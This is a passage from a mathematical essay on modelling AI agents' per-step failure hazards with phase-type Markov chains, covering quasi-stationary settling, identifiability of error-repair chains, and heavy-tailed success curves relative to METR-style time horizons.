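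Aalen and Gjessing illustrate the role of the starting point with a chain of five transient states in a line. The chain moves away from absorption at rate 1.5 and towards it at rate 1.0. When it starts next to the absorbing state, the hazard falls. From the far end it rises, and from the middle it rises and then falls. In all three cases it settles at 0.037. The next chain applies the idea to an agent that can have up to two live errors:

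| From / to | No errors | One error | Two errors | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **No errors** | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| **One error** | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 |
| **Two errors** | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |

An agent that starts with no errors has a hazard that rises from zero to about 0.5%. If it takes over work with two errors, the hazard starts at 20% and falls to the same level. With one inherited error, the hazard is zero on the first step, peaks at 2.2% on the third and then declines to about 0.5%. The rules are the same in all three cases, so a difference between two agents' curves doesn't show that they go wrong in different ways unless both started with the same number of errors.

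Mixing two kinds of run can also produce a hump in the hazard, without a loop. For example, half of all runs might have a constant 1% hazard per step, while the other half have a 20% chance of an error at each step and fail on their second error. The pooled hazard then climbs from 0.5% at step 1 to 5.5% at step 7, and falls towards 1% as runs in the second group fail.

The opposite shape, a hazard that falls and then rises, is called a bathtub. Reliability engineers associate it with machines that have early defects and later wear out, and Aalen and Gjessing note that phase-type models can produce it. Suppose an agent misreads its instructions in 10% of runs and then fails with probability 0.3 per step, while the other 90% of runs follow the three-error series above. The hazard starts at 3%, mostly because of the misread instructions. It falls to 0.18% at step 13, when few of the runs with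 misread instructions remain, and then rises towards 3% as errors accumulate in the others.

These structures also give different ratios of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon, two figures that are often available when the full curve is not. The ratios below are calculated by interpolating between whole steps.

| Structure | Hazard at step 1 | At step 10 | At step 50 | In the long run | 80% horizon as share of 50% horizon |
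|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal exit chances of 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 0.32 |
| Three errors in series | 0 | 0.08% | 0.93% | 3% | 0.58 |
| Two parallel branches | 10.5% | 3.4% | 1.0% | 1% | 0.21 |
| Loop, starting with one error | 0 | 0.73% | 0.51% | 0.51% | 0.23 |
| Bathtub mixture | 3% | 0.21% | 0.93% | 3% | 0.48 |

A ratio below 0.32 suggests a hazard that falls over most of the range, and a ratio above it suggests one that rises. The ratio is a poor guide to the hazard on short tasks, because the parallel and looped chains have nearly equal ratios even though the hazard on the first step is at its highest in one and zero in the other.

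### What a finite chain cannot do

In 1990 Colm O'Cinneide proved exactly which continuous distributions are phase-type. As Pulungan states the result, a distribution on the non-negative numbers qualifies if it is instant absorption or if it meets two conditions:

1. Its density is strictly positive at every time after zero.
2. Its Laplace transform, the expected value of e^(−sT), is a ratio of two polynomials in s and has a real pole strictly to the right of the real parts of all its other poles.

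A pole is a value of s at which the denominator is zero after common factors are cancelled. Each pole contributes a term to the density. A real pole at −λ gives a term that decays like e^(−λt), possibly multiplied by a power of t, and a pair of complex poles gives a decaying wave. The second condition therefore requires that the slowest-decaying terms do not oscillate. A density proportional to e^(−t)(1 + cos t) violates both conditions because it is zero at t = π and its wave decays no faster than the rest of the curve. A finite continuous-time chain can make early failure very unlikely, but it cannot represent an agent that is completely safe for its first hour and at risk afterwards. If the chain can reach absorption at all, it has some chance of doing so in any interval, however short.

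The number of states limits how small the spread of a phase-type distribution can be. The usual measure of spread is the squared coefficient of variation, the variance divided by the square of the mean, which is 1 for an exponential distribution and 0 for a fixed time. Aldous and Shepp proved in *The least variable phase type distribution is erlang* (1987) that it is at least 1/n for a distribution with n phases, and that the Erlang distribution attains this minimum. O'Cinneide showed in *Phase-Type Distributions and Majorization* (1991) that the Erlang is also the least variable in a stronger sense, which compares whole distributions and not just their variances.

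A chain therefore needs many phases to model a sharp drop in a success curve. If failure times have a standard deviation of 10% of their mean, the chain needs at least 100 phases. An Erlang chain needs nearly 70 stages even for a moderately steep curve, where the 80% horizon is 90% of the 50% horizon.

A related result limits how safe short tasks can be. O'Cinneide conjectured, and Yao proved in 2002, that the density of a distribution with m phases cannot grow faster than tᵐ⁻¹. More precisely, f(t)/tᵐ⁻¹ never increases, as He and colleagues explain. It follows that the probability of failure by time t, divided by tᵐ, never increases either. An agent with a 50% horizon of T50 must then have a 99% horizon of at most

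0.02^(1/m) · T50.

The 99% horizon can be at most 14% of T50 for two phases, 27% for three and 68% for ten. The bound is loose: for a single phase it is 2%, while the actual value is 1.45%. But a measured 99% horizon at half of T50 would still rule out every continuous chain with five or fewer phases.

Discrete chains can be sharper. A chain that moves through n states, one per step and with certainty, fails at exactly step n. Its states simply count the steps, so a cliff at step 1,000 takes 1,000 of them. Horváth derived the general minimum for discrete chains without loops. When the mean life μ is longer than n steps, the squared coefficient of variation is at least

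1/n − 1/μ.

The three-error series has a mean life of 100 steps and meets this bound exactly, at 0.323. The running example without repair is close to its bound, at 0.51 against a minimum of 0.48. With repair at r = 0.25, its value rises to 0.97, nearly that of a one-state chain, so the two-state structure is almost invisible in the survival curve.

Long chains are still practical to compute if most pairs of states have no direct transition between them. The Munch Group's *Introduction to Phase-Type Distributions* describes phasic, a software library that stores only the transitions that exist. Its developers report that it runs orders of magnitude faster than methods based on full matrices.

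### Different chains with the same curve

The running example with r = 0.25 has a twin that never repairs anything. The twin's agent moves from a first stage to a second with probability s₁ at each step, and from the second stage to failure with probability s₂. The survival curves of the two chains are identical if

s₁ + s₂ = q + r + b and s₁s₂ = qb.

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25, s₁ and s₂ add up to 0.33 and multiply to 0.0015, so s₁ ≈ 0.0046 and s₂ ≈ 0.325.

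The proof takes a few lines. Every matrix with two rows and two columns satisfies Q² = (trace)Q − (determinant)I, where the trace is the sum of the diagonal entries. For the running example the trace is 1.67 and the determinant is 0.6715. Multiplying by αQⁿ on the left and **1** on the right gives

S(n + 2) = 1.67 S(n + 1) − 0.6715 S(n).

The two conditions on s₁ and s₂ give the twin the same trace and determinant as the original chain, so both curves follow the same rule. Neither chain can fail on the first step, so both have S(0) = S(1) = 1. The rule and these two values determine the rest of the curve, so the two curves are identical.

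The two chains have the same mean life of 220 steps but describe very different agents. In the original, the agent makes an error about every 33 clean steps and repairs five errors out of six. In the twin, it works for an average of 217 steps before its first error, which ruins the run within about three steps.

Many other chains give this curve, since it determines only q + r + b and qb. For example, q = 0.0104, r = 0.175 and b = 0.144 give the same survival probabilities and an eventual repair rate of 54.8%, the rate Duan and colleagues observed on desktop tasks. Across all the clean/contaminated/failed chains that fit the curve, the share of errors the agent eventually repairs ranges from zero to 94%, so even a perfectly measured survival curve would barely constrain that share.

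Someone deciding how to improve the agent needs to know which chain is right. Suppose a safeguard such as automatic backups halves the chance that an existing error becomes fatal. Survival at 100 steps then rises from 0.64 to 0.79 in the chain with repair, because the agent has more time to fix its errors, but only to 0.65 in the twin, where the error remains and soon ends the run anyway.

Other kinds of data can separate the two. Inspecting the runs that survive to step 50 would reveal a live error in about 9% of them if the agent repairs errors, and in 1.4% if it doesn't. If graders rejected any work with a leftover error, success at 100 steps would also differ, at 0.58 with repair and 0.63 without. Logs that show errors disappearing would show most directly which is right.

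The loop-free twin exists because this chain's eigenvalues are real and positive. In discrete time, the match fails if repair is so fast that r exceeds (1 − q)(1 − b), about 0.92 here. For continuous time, Pulungan cites a general theorem that a phase-type distribution has a loop-free representation exactly when all its poles are real. The loop-free chain may need more states than the original.

Some loops do produce complex poles and so leave a trace in the curve, but it can be faint. One of Pulungan's examples models the Hubble Space Telescope, which launched with six working gyroscopes. They fail one by one and last a year on average. When only one or two are left, the telescope can enter a sleep mode and wait for a repair that restores all six. This cycle gives the distribution of the time until the telescope crashes two pairs of complex poles, so no loop-free chain reproduces it exactly.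 Each pair adds a wave to the curve. The slower of the two waves shrinks by a factor of about 27 each year relative to the main term, which takes about 20 years to halve. Someone trying to find out whether repairs happen would therefore see no difference over almost all of the curve.

Other chains also give the same survival curve as the parallel branches with hazards of 1% and 20%. Horváth shows how to rewrite any discrete chain without loops as a single series that runs can enter at different points, and also as a chain in which every run starts in the same state. In the second form of the parallel example, every run begins in an early stage and leaves it with probability 0.2 at each step. When it leaves, it fails with probability 0.525 and otherwise moves to a later stage, where the hazard is 1% per step. The first-step hazard is 0.2 × 0.525 = 0.105, the same as for the parallel branches,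 and the two survival curves agree at every later step.

In the rewritten version, all runs start out alike, and each surviving run actually becomes safer after the early stage. The two versions illustrate the ambiguity between a mix of easy and hard tasks and an agent that grows safer as it works.

The mismatch grows with the size of the chain. A discrete chain with n transient states has n² + n − 1 free parameters, by Horváth's count, but a loop-free chain in its simplest form has only 2n − 1. With two states the counts are 5 and 3, and with five states they are 29 and 9. If a modeller fits the full five-state matrix to a survival curve alone, many different sets of transition probabilities will fit equally well.

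## How a chain settles to a constant failure rate

The hazard of an absorbing chain changes only while the mix of states among the surviving runs changes. If an agent can move back and forth between good and bad states, that mix usually settles after a while, and the hazard is then constant, even if some states are far more dangerous than others. An agent that makes errors, repairs most of them and occasionally fails can therefore have almost the same success curve as an agent with a fixed chance of failing at every step.

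### The quasi-stationary distribution

A quasi-stationary distribution is a mix of transient states that stays the same from step to step among the runs that survive. Individual runs still move between states, and some fail, but the proportions among the survivors hold steady. Written as a row vector ν whose entries sum to 1, it satisfies

νQ = ρν

for some number ρ. Adding up the entries on both sides gives νQ**1** = ρ, so a fraction ρ of the runs survive the step, and the survivors are again distributed as ν. After n steps the surviving fraction is

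νQⁿ**1** = ρⁿ.

A run that starts from ν thus has a constant hazard of 1 − ρ from its first step. *Quasi-stationary distributions and population processes* (Méléard and Villemonais, 2011) proves that the hazard is also constant for any Markov process started from a quasi-stationary distribution.

Real runs don't start in ν, so the mix has to move towards it. John Darroch and Eugene Seneta proved in 1965 that it does so in any finite chain that meets two conditions. The chain must be irreducible, meaning that every transient state can lead to every other, and aperiodic, meaning that it doesn't cycle through its states in a fixed rhythm. Then Q has one eigenvalue ρ that is positive and larger in absolute value than all the others. This is the dominant eigenvalue, and for large n

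Qⁿ ≈ ρⁿuν,

where u is a column vector with Qu = ρu, scaled so that νu = 1. It follows that

S(n) ≈ (αu)ρⁿ.

The starting mix α affects long-run survival only through the constant αu. As the number of steps grows, the mix of states among surviving runs tends to ν and the hazard tends to 1 − ρ.

The speed of settling depends on λ₂, the eigenvalue with the second-largest absolute value. It adds a term proportional to λ₂ⁿ to the survival curve, whose main term is proportional to ρⁿ. The distance between the hazard and its limit is therefore multiplied by about |λ₂|/ρ at each step. It falls to about 37% of its earlier value over the relaxation time, which is 1/ln(ρ/|λ₂|) steps. Méléard and Villemonais work in continuous time, where the speed is the difference between the two slowest decay rates.

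### Settling in the running example

With q = 0.03, b = 0.05 and r = 0.25, the eigenvalues of Q solve λ² − 1.67λ + 0.6715 = 0, which gives ρ = 0.9954 and λ₂ = 0.6746. The quasi-stationary distribution is ν = (0.908, 0.092), so about 9% of surviving runs contain a live error. Each of these has a 5% chance of failing on the next step, so the limiting hazard is 0.092 × 0.05 = 0.0046, which equals 1 − ρ. Once the hazard has settled, the number of surviving runs halves every 150 steps.

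The ratio λ₂/ρ is 0.68 and the relaxation time is 2.6 steps, so settling is quick:

| Step | Hazard, starting clean | Hazard, starting contaminated |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5.00% |
| 2 | 0.15% | 3.68% |
| 3 | 0.25% | 2.72% |
| 5 | 0.36% | 1.54% |
| 7 | 0.42% | 0.97% |
| 10 | 0.45% | 0.62% |
| 20 | 0.46% | 0.46% |

If a run starts clean, the hazard passes 90% of its limit on the seventh step, when only 1.5% of runs have failed. A contaminated start delays coming within 10% of the limit until the fourteenth step, because the hazard starts ten times further from the limit and the distance shrinks at the same rate in both cases.

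For a clean start, the exact survival curve is

S(n) = 1.0144 × 0.9954ⁿ − 0.0144 × 0.6746ⁿ.

The second term is negligible after about ten steps. The remaining geometric curve has a leading constant 1.4% above 1, which delays the fall in survival by about three steps, so survival reaches one half at step 153 although the settled half-life is 150. For a contaminated start, the leading constant is 0.8585. An agent that inherits a live error therefore has about 85% of the survival chance of one that starts clean, on any long task. The inherited error raises the hazard only in the early steps.

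An estimate of ν from logs depends on which runs are included. Méléard and Villemonais show that conditioning on survival far into the future gives a different mix, with each entry of ν multiplied by the matching entry of u. In the running example, 9.2% of all runs still going at step 50 are contaminated at that step, compared with 7.9% of those that will survive for a long time afterwards. A study of only successful runs would therefore underestimate how often agents carry live errors.

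The limiting hazard also has a simple approximation. The loop-free twin of this chain had rates s₁ and s₂ with s₁ + s₂ = q + r + b and s₁s₂ = qb, and these rates are 1 − ρ and 1 − λ₂. Dividing the product by s₂ gives

1 − ρ = qb / (q + r + b − (1 − ρ)).

When 1 − ρ is small compared with q + r + b, dropping it from the denominator leaves

1 − ρ ≈ qb / (q + r + b).

The long-run failure rate is approximately bq/(q + r + b), because q/(q + r + b) approximates the share of surviving runs that are contaminated, and b is the chance that a contaminated run fails at each step. For the running example, this approximation is exactly the reciprocal of the mean life of 220 steps, or 0.00455, which is about 1.4% below the exact failure rate.

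If repair is much faster than both errors and failures, the formula simplifies to qb/r. Halving the error rate, halving the failure rate and doubling the repair rate then all have about the same effect, which explains why the three changes gave similar survival at 100 steps. Without repair (r = 0), the unsimplified formula is inaccurate, giving 1.9% when the true limit is 3%.

### Why the hazard rises or falls on the way

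In the running example, 9.2% of surviving runs are contaminated under ν. If the share starts below that, new errors add to it faster than repairs and failures reduce it, so the share grows and the hazard rises to its limit. If it starts above 9.2%, repairs and failures outweigh new errors, and the hazard falls to its limit.

Aalen and Gjessing propose comparing the starting state with the quasi-stationary distribution as a general way to explain the shape of a hazard. In their chain of five states in a line, this distribution puts 43% of survivors in the state furthest from absorption and only 3.7% in the state next to it. Those 3.7% fail at rate 1.0, so the hazard settles at 0.037. The hazard rises over time if runs start in the furthest state, because they are safer there than the typical survivor, and falls if they start next to absorption, because they are in more danger there. They also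 cite Julian Keilson's theorem that the hazard always falls for runs starting next to absorption in a continuous-time chain that moves only between neighbouring states.

The rule is less dependable for other starting points. *The shape of the hazard rate for finite continuous-time birth-death processes* (Crossman, Coolen-Schrijner and Coolen, 2011) shows that the hazard's shape can be predicted from the quasi-stationary distribution only under specific conditions. The earlier chain, in which an agent can have up to two live errors, is an example. In its quasi-stationary distribution, 85% of surviving runs have no errors, 13% have one and 2.6% have two. A run that starts with one error has more errors than most surviving runs, yet its hazard starts at zero and only later overshoots the limit. With more than two states, a definition of "healthier than ν" must account for each state's exit chance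 and how soon that state can lead to failure.

### Mortality plateaus

Demographers found the same pattern in death rates. Human mortality rises roughly exponentially through adult life (the Gompertz law), but at extreme ages the rise slows and may stop. Steinsaltz and Evans, in *Quasistationary distributions for one-dimensional diffusions with killing*, note that the flattening is well established in fruit flies too.

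The usual explanations for why death rates level off were that frail individuals die first, leaving a hardier group, or that ageing itself slows down. Several researchers also built Markov models of ageing whose death rates levelled off, but they calculated the plateau separately for each model. Steinsaltz and Evans argued in *Markov mortality models* (2004) that the plateau is a generic result of convergence to a quasi-stationary distribution. Once the chain has converged, the mix of conditions among survivors stays constant, and so does the death rate, even though each survivor's condition can go on changing. This requires neither slower ageing nor inborn differences between individuals.

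The paper also warns anyone fitting such models that the early part of the hazard curve depends on the starting mix, although the late plateau is almost unavoidable. It shows that one popular model can reproduce any reasonable hazard curve with a suitable starting mix.

We can't tell what causes a plateau in the failure rate from the plateau alone. *Mortality implications of mortality plateaus* (Missov and Vaupel, 2015) describes a family of models in which unobserved differences between individuals produce a plateau. For agents, the difficulty of a task would correspond to an individual's inborn frailty.

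### When failure is nearly exponential from the start

Once the hazard settles to a constant, the rest of the survival curve is approximately exponential. The whole curve looks exponential only if the chain settles before many runs fail. Keilson's 1979 book *Markov Chain Models: Rarity and Exponentiality* developed the general principle that when a process mixes quickly, the time it takes to reach a rarely visited state is approximately exponentially distributed.

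David Aldous and Mark Brown turned this into a precise bound in 1992. They considered reversible chains, in which the long-run traffic between any two states is equal in both directions. Suppose such a chain starts in its long-run mix, has relaxation time τ and takes an average time m to reach the failure state. Its survival curve then differs from an exponential curve with the same mean by at most

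τ/m

at any time. With a relaxation time of 3 steps and a mean life of 220, the difference is at most 1.4 percentage points. Berestycki, Hermon and Teyssier (2026), in *Stationary hitting times on vertex-transitive graphs*, refine the approximation for all reversible chains, and in some highly symmetric ones their error term is the square of the original.

Neither assumption fits agents well. A cycle of planning, acting and reading results runs mostly in one direction, so it isn't reversible, and new runs don't start in a long-run mix. *Asymptotically exponential hitting times and metastability* (Fernandez, Manzo and colleagues, 2015) needs neither assumption. It requires instead that the process return to a reference state, or fail, much sooner than the average time to failure. In the running example, the natural reference state is clean. A contaminated run takes 3.3 steps on average to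 become clean or fail, compared with a mean life of 220 steps. With r = 0, it takes 20 steps and the mean life is only 53, so the condition isn't met.

Even when the two timescales are far apart, many runs can fail before the failure rate settles if they start close to failure. Méléard and Villemonais simulate a population capped at 100, in which each individual gives birth at rate 1.1 and dies at rate 1. The extinction rate settles at about 0.00006, and the mix of sizes among surviving populations settles at a rate roughly 1,800 times higher. Populations that start with 100 individuals reach this quasi-stationary mix almost at once, but when they start with a single individual, about 91% have died out by the time the survivors come close to it. An agent that often misunderstands a task at the start could behave similarly, with many early failures followed by a low, steady failure rate.

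### Chains that settle late or never

If an agent never repairs errors, the running example is no longer irreducible. The hazard still converges to 3%, but the relaxation time is 48 steps, and half of all runs fail by step 44. The hazard passes 90% of its limit only at step 75, after 77% of runs have failed, so the settled hazard describes a small minority of runs.

In the three-error series, all the eigenvalues equal 0.97, so |λ₂|/ρ is 1 and the hazard approaches its limit more slowly than at any geometric rate. It takes about 600 steps to pass 90% of the limit, and by then fewer than two runs in a million are left.

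If a chain has separate classes, such as parallel branches, runs on one branch cannot move to another. Each branch has its own quasi-stationary distribution, and the pooled hazard eventually settles at that of the safest branch, however rare that branch is. Suppose 1% of tasks are easy, with a hazard of 1% per step, and the other 99% have a hazard of 10%. The pooled hazard tends to 1%, but slowly. After 48 steps only 1.2% of runs survive, and only half of those are on easy tasks. The eventual hazard is therefore a poor estimate of the hazard of a typical task, which is 10%.

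An irreducible chain can still settle slowly. In the earlier chain with obvious and hidden errors, the relaxation time is 18 steps instead of 2.6. From a clean start, the hazard passes 90% of its 0.77% limit only at step 32, by which time 15% of runs have failed. Hidden errors also accumulate among the surviving runs because agents soon repair the obvious ones. They are a fifth of new errors but 63% of live errors in the quasi-stationary distribution.

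Suppose an agent alternates between writing code, which is safe, and deploying it, which carries a 2% risk of irreversible failure. The hazard per step alternates between 0 and 2% and never settles to a constant, but its average over each pair of steps is constant at 1%.

Changes in the underlying rates are harder to deal with. If the error rate in the running example doubles from 0.03 to 0.06, the limiting hazard rises from 0.46% to 0.85%, and the actual hazard makes most of that rise within a few steps. A slow, steady rise in the error rate would raise the hazard throughout the run. A learning agent's hazard would fall for the same reason.

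**Infinitely many states.** The guarantee of a positive limit applies to finite chains. Aalen and Gjessing extend their line of states without end, so that a run can always move further from failure. If the rate of moving away, a, is below the rate of moving closer, c, the hazard settles at

a + c − 2√(ac).

This limit shrinks to zero as a approaches c. At a = c no quasi-stationary distribution exists, and survival falls more slowly than any exponential curve. *Population processes with unbounded extinction rate conditioned to non-extinction* (Champagnat and Villemonais, 2018) gives conditions under which an infinite chain settles at an exponential rate from any start. For populations described by a single number, the main requirement is a strong enough pull back from very large values.

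### Settling as an explanation for agents

Quasi-stationarity could explain a flat agent hazard only if the effects of an agent's errors fade quickly compared with the length of a task. The evidence is mixed. The median repair that Duan and colleagues recorded took two or three steps, which suggests quick settling. *Capable but Unreliable* (2026) compares repeated runs of the same model on the same task and finds that one step off the usual solution path raises by 22.7 percentage points the chance that the next step is also off it.

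The paper interprets this as a drift that builds up over a run. In a two-state chain of on-path and off-path steps, however, the difference between those two probabilities is the second eigenvalue. The effect of a stray step would then be about 5 points after two steps and 1 point after three, so it would fade very quickly. This assumes that only being off the path carries over from one step to the next, but an agent with a false belief might keep making ordinary-looking calls for a long time.

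Wang and colleagues found errors that persisted in this way. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of their 95 failed runs, but no response fully removed the faulty state. Typically the agent changed its next action but kept the belief that had caused the problem. These figures can't be used to estimate a repair rate, because the sample excludes runs that agents rescued. But they do suggest that some errors last for the rest of a run. If so, the chain with hidden errors is a better model than the one with a single contaminated state.

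A second difficulty is that quasi-stationarity concerns steps within a run. A constant hazard per step implies a constant hazard per human-minute only if all the tasks follow the same chain and the number of agent steps grows in proportion to human time. If a task that takes a person four times as long needs only twice as many agent steps, the hazard per human-minute halves each time task length quadruples, even though the hazard per step stays constant.

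A hazard can also be constant from the start, without any settling. Ord explains a constant hazard by supposing that a task consists of many independent subtasks and that failing any one fails the whole task. He takes a constant hazard as indirect evidence for this structure, and as a sign that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes. The running example is a counterexample to the second inference. Its agent repairs five out of six errors, yet its survival curve stays within 1.4 percentage points of the geometric curve 0.9954ⁿ throughout.

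The two explanations differ most on very short tasks. If runs start clean and then settle to a constant failure rate, they are less likely to fail in the first few steps than later. The 99% horizon in the running example is about 4.8 steps, or 3.1% of the 50% horizon, while a constant hazard gives 1.45%. The 80% horizons are nearly the same, at 34% and 32% of the 50% horizon. Telling the curves apart would therefore require horizons at very high success rates, which METR doesn't publish.

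Inserting an error partway through a run would be a more direct test. In the running example, the hazard jumps to 5% after an error and takes about 14 steps to return to within 10% of its usual level. If subtasks were independent, an error in one would either make the whole task fail or have no effect on the next subtask. The experiments in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* are already evidence against full independence, because models made more mistakes when their context contained earlier ones.

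The 2026 reanalyses point to a falling hazard, which settling from a clean start also does not easily explain. In the running example, the hazard only rises when runs start clean. It could fall only if runs began in a worse state than the one they settle into, or if something outside the chain differed, such as the difficulty of the tasks.

Direct measurements of the hazard at each step would help, but they are scarce. The closest is *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), which follows agents for up to 20 steps and models the chance at each step that an agent makes its first "claim", the action that ends its episode. The model has a separate baseline for every step, so it could show a hazard that levels off. But a claim is a decision specific to that experiment, and its timing needn't match that of irreversible failure on an ordinary task. Nobody seems to have published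 a comparable curve for such failure.

An alternative is to estimate Q from logs, as *Measuring the Unmeasurable* does, and calculate ρ and λ₂ from Q. But if the states record only visible activity, such as reading a file or running a test, the fitted chain could miss hidden errors. If those errors drive the slowest process, settling would look much faster than it is.

Detecting the initial rise in the failure rate by counting failures directly would take a lot of data. In the running example, about 19 of 1,000 runs fail in the first seven steps, compared with about 32 if the hazard were constant at its settled level. Such counts vary randomly by around five, so 1,000 runs are barely enough to detect the rise, even if researchers can date every failure to the exact step.

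## Heavy tails and success rates that stop falling

In a finite chain that settles, the fraction of surviving runs that fail in each further unit of work eventually becomes constant. If the hazard instead keeps falling toward zero, the survival curve has a heavy tail, meaning that it eventually exceeds every exponential curve, however slowly that curve falls. At 1,000 times the 50% horizon (T50), the chance of success is about 10⁻³⁰¹ under a constant hazard and 0.1% on the curve 1/(1 + t/T50).

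### Why a finite chain has an exponential tail

The earlier argument that Qⁿ shrinks to zero also bounds the tail. In a chain with m transient states, fixed transition probabilities and a route to failure from every state, m steps are always enough to reach failure, because a shortest route never visits a state twice. If δ is the chance of failing within m steps from the safest state, then

S(jm) ≤ (1 − δ)ʲ for every whole number j,

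and survival stays below a falling exponential curve. In the running example with r = 0.25, m is 2 and δ is 0.0015, so the half-life can be at most 924 steps. The actual settled half-life is 150. The same argument works in continuous time, with any fixed interval in place of the m steps.

Insurers have the same difficulty with very large claims. *Matrix Mittag-Leffler distributions and modeling heavy-tailed risks* (2019) calls ordinary phase-type distributions inadequate for such claims. A model can have a heavy tail only if it drops one of the assumptions in the proof.

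### Infinitely many states, or a clock that slows

One option is to drop the limit on the number of states. Consider again Aalen and Gjessing's endless line of states, with moves towards and away from failure both at rate 1. For a run that starts next to failure, survival at large t is approximately

S(t) ≈ 1/√(πt),

or 5.6% at t = 100 and 0.56% at t = 10,000. The hazard keeps falling because long-surviving runs have usually wandered far from failure. An agent would need an unlimited number of degrees of safety to behave like this.

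Hansjörg Albrecher and Mogens Bladt keep the number of states finite in *Inhomogeneous phase-type distributions and heavy tails* and let the rates change with time. In the simplest version, every rate in the matrix A is multiplied by the same factor λ(t). The chain then behaves like an ordinary one whose clock reads C(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(u) du, and

S(t) = αe^(A·C(t))**1**.

If λ(t) = 1/(1 + t), clock time is ln(1 + t), and a single state with failure rate a has power-law survival (1 + t)^(−a). If clock time is tᵏ instead, the same state has a Weibull survival curve. One can fit such a model by converting the data to clock time and fitting an ordinary phase-type distribution. *Fitting inhomogeneous phase-type distributions to data* (2020) reports excellent fits to heavy-tailed data with only a few states.

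An agent's errors, repairs and failures could all slow down together, per unit of human time, if they happen at steady rates per agent step and the number of steps grows more slowly than human time. In the earlier example, quadrupling human time only doubles the agent's steps, so the number of steps grows as √t. A constant hazard per step then gives S(t) = e^(−c√t), a Weibull curve with k = ½.

### A continuous spread of failure rates

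The remaining option is to give each task its own constant hazard, drawn from a continuous distribution. When a pool contains only two hazards, its overall hazard settles at the lower one. If the distribution extends down to zero, the overall hazard keeps falling toward zero instead of settling at a positive value.

The gamma distribution makes the calculation easy. Suppose the hazards have mean μ and variance θμ², so that θ measures their relative spread. Their density is proportional to λ^(1/θ − 1)e^(−λ/(θμ)). To find pooled survival, multiply this density by e^(−λt) and integrate over λ. The extra factor changes 1/(θμ) to 1/(θμ) + t in the exponent, and the integral shrinks accordingly:

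S(t) = [(1/(θμ)) / (1/(θμ) + t)]^(1/θ) = (1 + θμt)^(−1/θ).

The pooled hazard is μ/(1 + θμt). It starts at the average hazard, μ, and falls towards zero as the riskier tasks drop out. The success curve approaches e^(−μt) as θ approaches zero, and equals 1/(1 + t/T50) at θ = 1.

| Spread θ | 80% horizon as share of T50 | 99% horizon as share of T50 | Success at 10 × T50 | Success at 100 × T50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
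| 0 (constant hazard) | 0.32 | 0.0145 | 0.1% | about 10⁻³⁰ |
| 0.5 | 0.28 | 0.0122 | 3.8% | 0.06% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.0101 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.0068 | 18% | 5.8% |

For the same 50% horizon, more spread means more success on very long tasks and less on short ones.

Statisticians call this curve a generalised Pareto distribution. *A sequential design for extreme quantiles estimation under binary sampling* (2020) uses it, along with the Weibull, to model resistance from trials with binary results. The paper warns that such trials carry too little information for a flexible model, and agent data have the same limitation.

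**Weibull curves.** The Weibull curve S(t) = exp(−(t/s)ᵏ) is also exactly a mixture of constant-hazard curves when k is below 1. By a theorem of Sergei Bernstein, a survival curve is such a mixture if its derivatives alternate in sign: the first negative, the second positive, and so on. With x = t/s, the Weibull curve satisfies

−S′(x) = k x^(k−1) S(x).

When k is below 1, the derivatives of x^(k−1) alternate in sign. By the product rule, if the derivatives of S alternate up to some order, the next one does too, so by induction they all alternate.

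The hazards R in this mixture follow a positive stable distribution, defined by the property that e^(−xR) averages to e^(−xᵏ). A task's hazard might have this distribution if it were the sum of many independent risks, dominated by a few large ones. For k = ½, the hazard at the 90th percentile of tasks is about 170 times the hazard at the 10th, and the mean hazard is infinite. *A note on mixture representations for the Linnik and Mittag-Leffler distributions* (Korolev and Zeifman, 2015) proves more generally that a Weibull curve is also a mixture of Weibull curves with any larger k. A pooled curve with k = 0.6 could therefore come from tasks whose individual hazards rise.

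**Log-logistic curves.** METR's logistic fit, written in terms of t, is the log-logistic curve

S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon. To see when this is a mixture of constant hazards, start from the identity

1/(1 + y) = ∫₀^∞ e^(−wy) e^(−w) dw

and set y = (t/h)^β. The log-logistic curve is then a mixture of Weibull curves with shape β. If β ≤ 1, each of those is a mixture of constant-hazard curves (or is one itself), so the log-logistic curve is too. The hazards follow what is now called the Mittag-Leffler distribution, which Korolev and Zeifman trace to work by Igor Kovalenko in 1965.

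If β is above 1, no such mixture exists, because a mixture of constant hazards never has a rising hazard. The hazard here, βt^(β−1)/(h^β + t^β), rises from zero until t = h(β − 1)^(1/β). For β = 1.2, the rise ends at 26% of the 50% horizon, where success is still 83%. The distinction therefore depends on short tasks, where agents rarely fail.

Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, turns this into a quick check. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is 4^(−1/β), so β ≤ 1 exactly when the ratio is at most ¼. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's original horizons of 15 and 59 minutes give a ratio of 0.254, just above ¼. METR's later estimates of 20 and 55 minutes, which *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) cites, give 0.36.

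A mixture of constant hazards can also be tested without fitting a curve. If a task with a constant hazard has success probability p, one four times as long with the same hazard has p⁴. The average of p⁴ across a mixture is never below the fourth power of the average p, so mixing can only raise success above the geometric prediction. Khanal and colleagues found that the model Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks four times as long, below the geometric prediction of 33.0%. They suggest that agents persist in their errors. The longer tasks may also have been harder per minute, since the inequality applies only if the distribution of hazards is the same at both lengths.

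### Imitating a heavy tail with a few exponentials

Although a finite chain cannot have a heavy tail, a small one can imitate it over a long range. In 1998 Anja Feldmann and Ward Whitt published a procedure that starts at the longest times, fits one exponential there, subtracts it and moves on to shorter times. By that kind of fit, four groups of tasks are enough to approximate 1/(1 + t/T50):

| Share of tasks | Half-life as multiple of T50 |
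|---|---|
| 56.8% | 0.5 |
| 37.2% | 3.2 |
| 5.45% | 30 |
| 0.55% | 400 |

The mixture stays within 1.5 percentage points of the target everywhere, and within 20% of the target's value up to 1,000 times T50. At 10,000 times T50, the target is still one in ten thousand, but the mixture has dropped to about two in ten billion. *Modeling and analysis of power-tail distributions via classical teletraffic methods* (2000) reports a similar method for communication networks that also needs only a few exponentials.

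This works because an exponential curve falls from 90% to 10% as t grows by a factor of 22. If the half-lives are roughly a factor of ten apart, each group's curve begins its main decline as the previous group's curve approaches zero.

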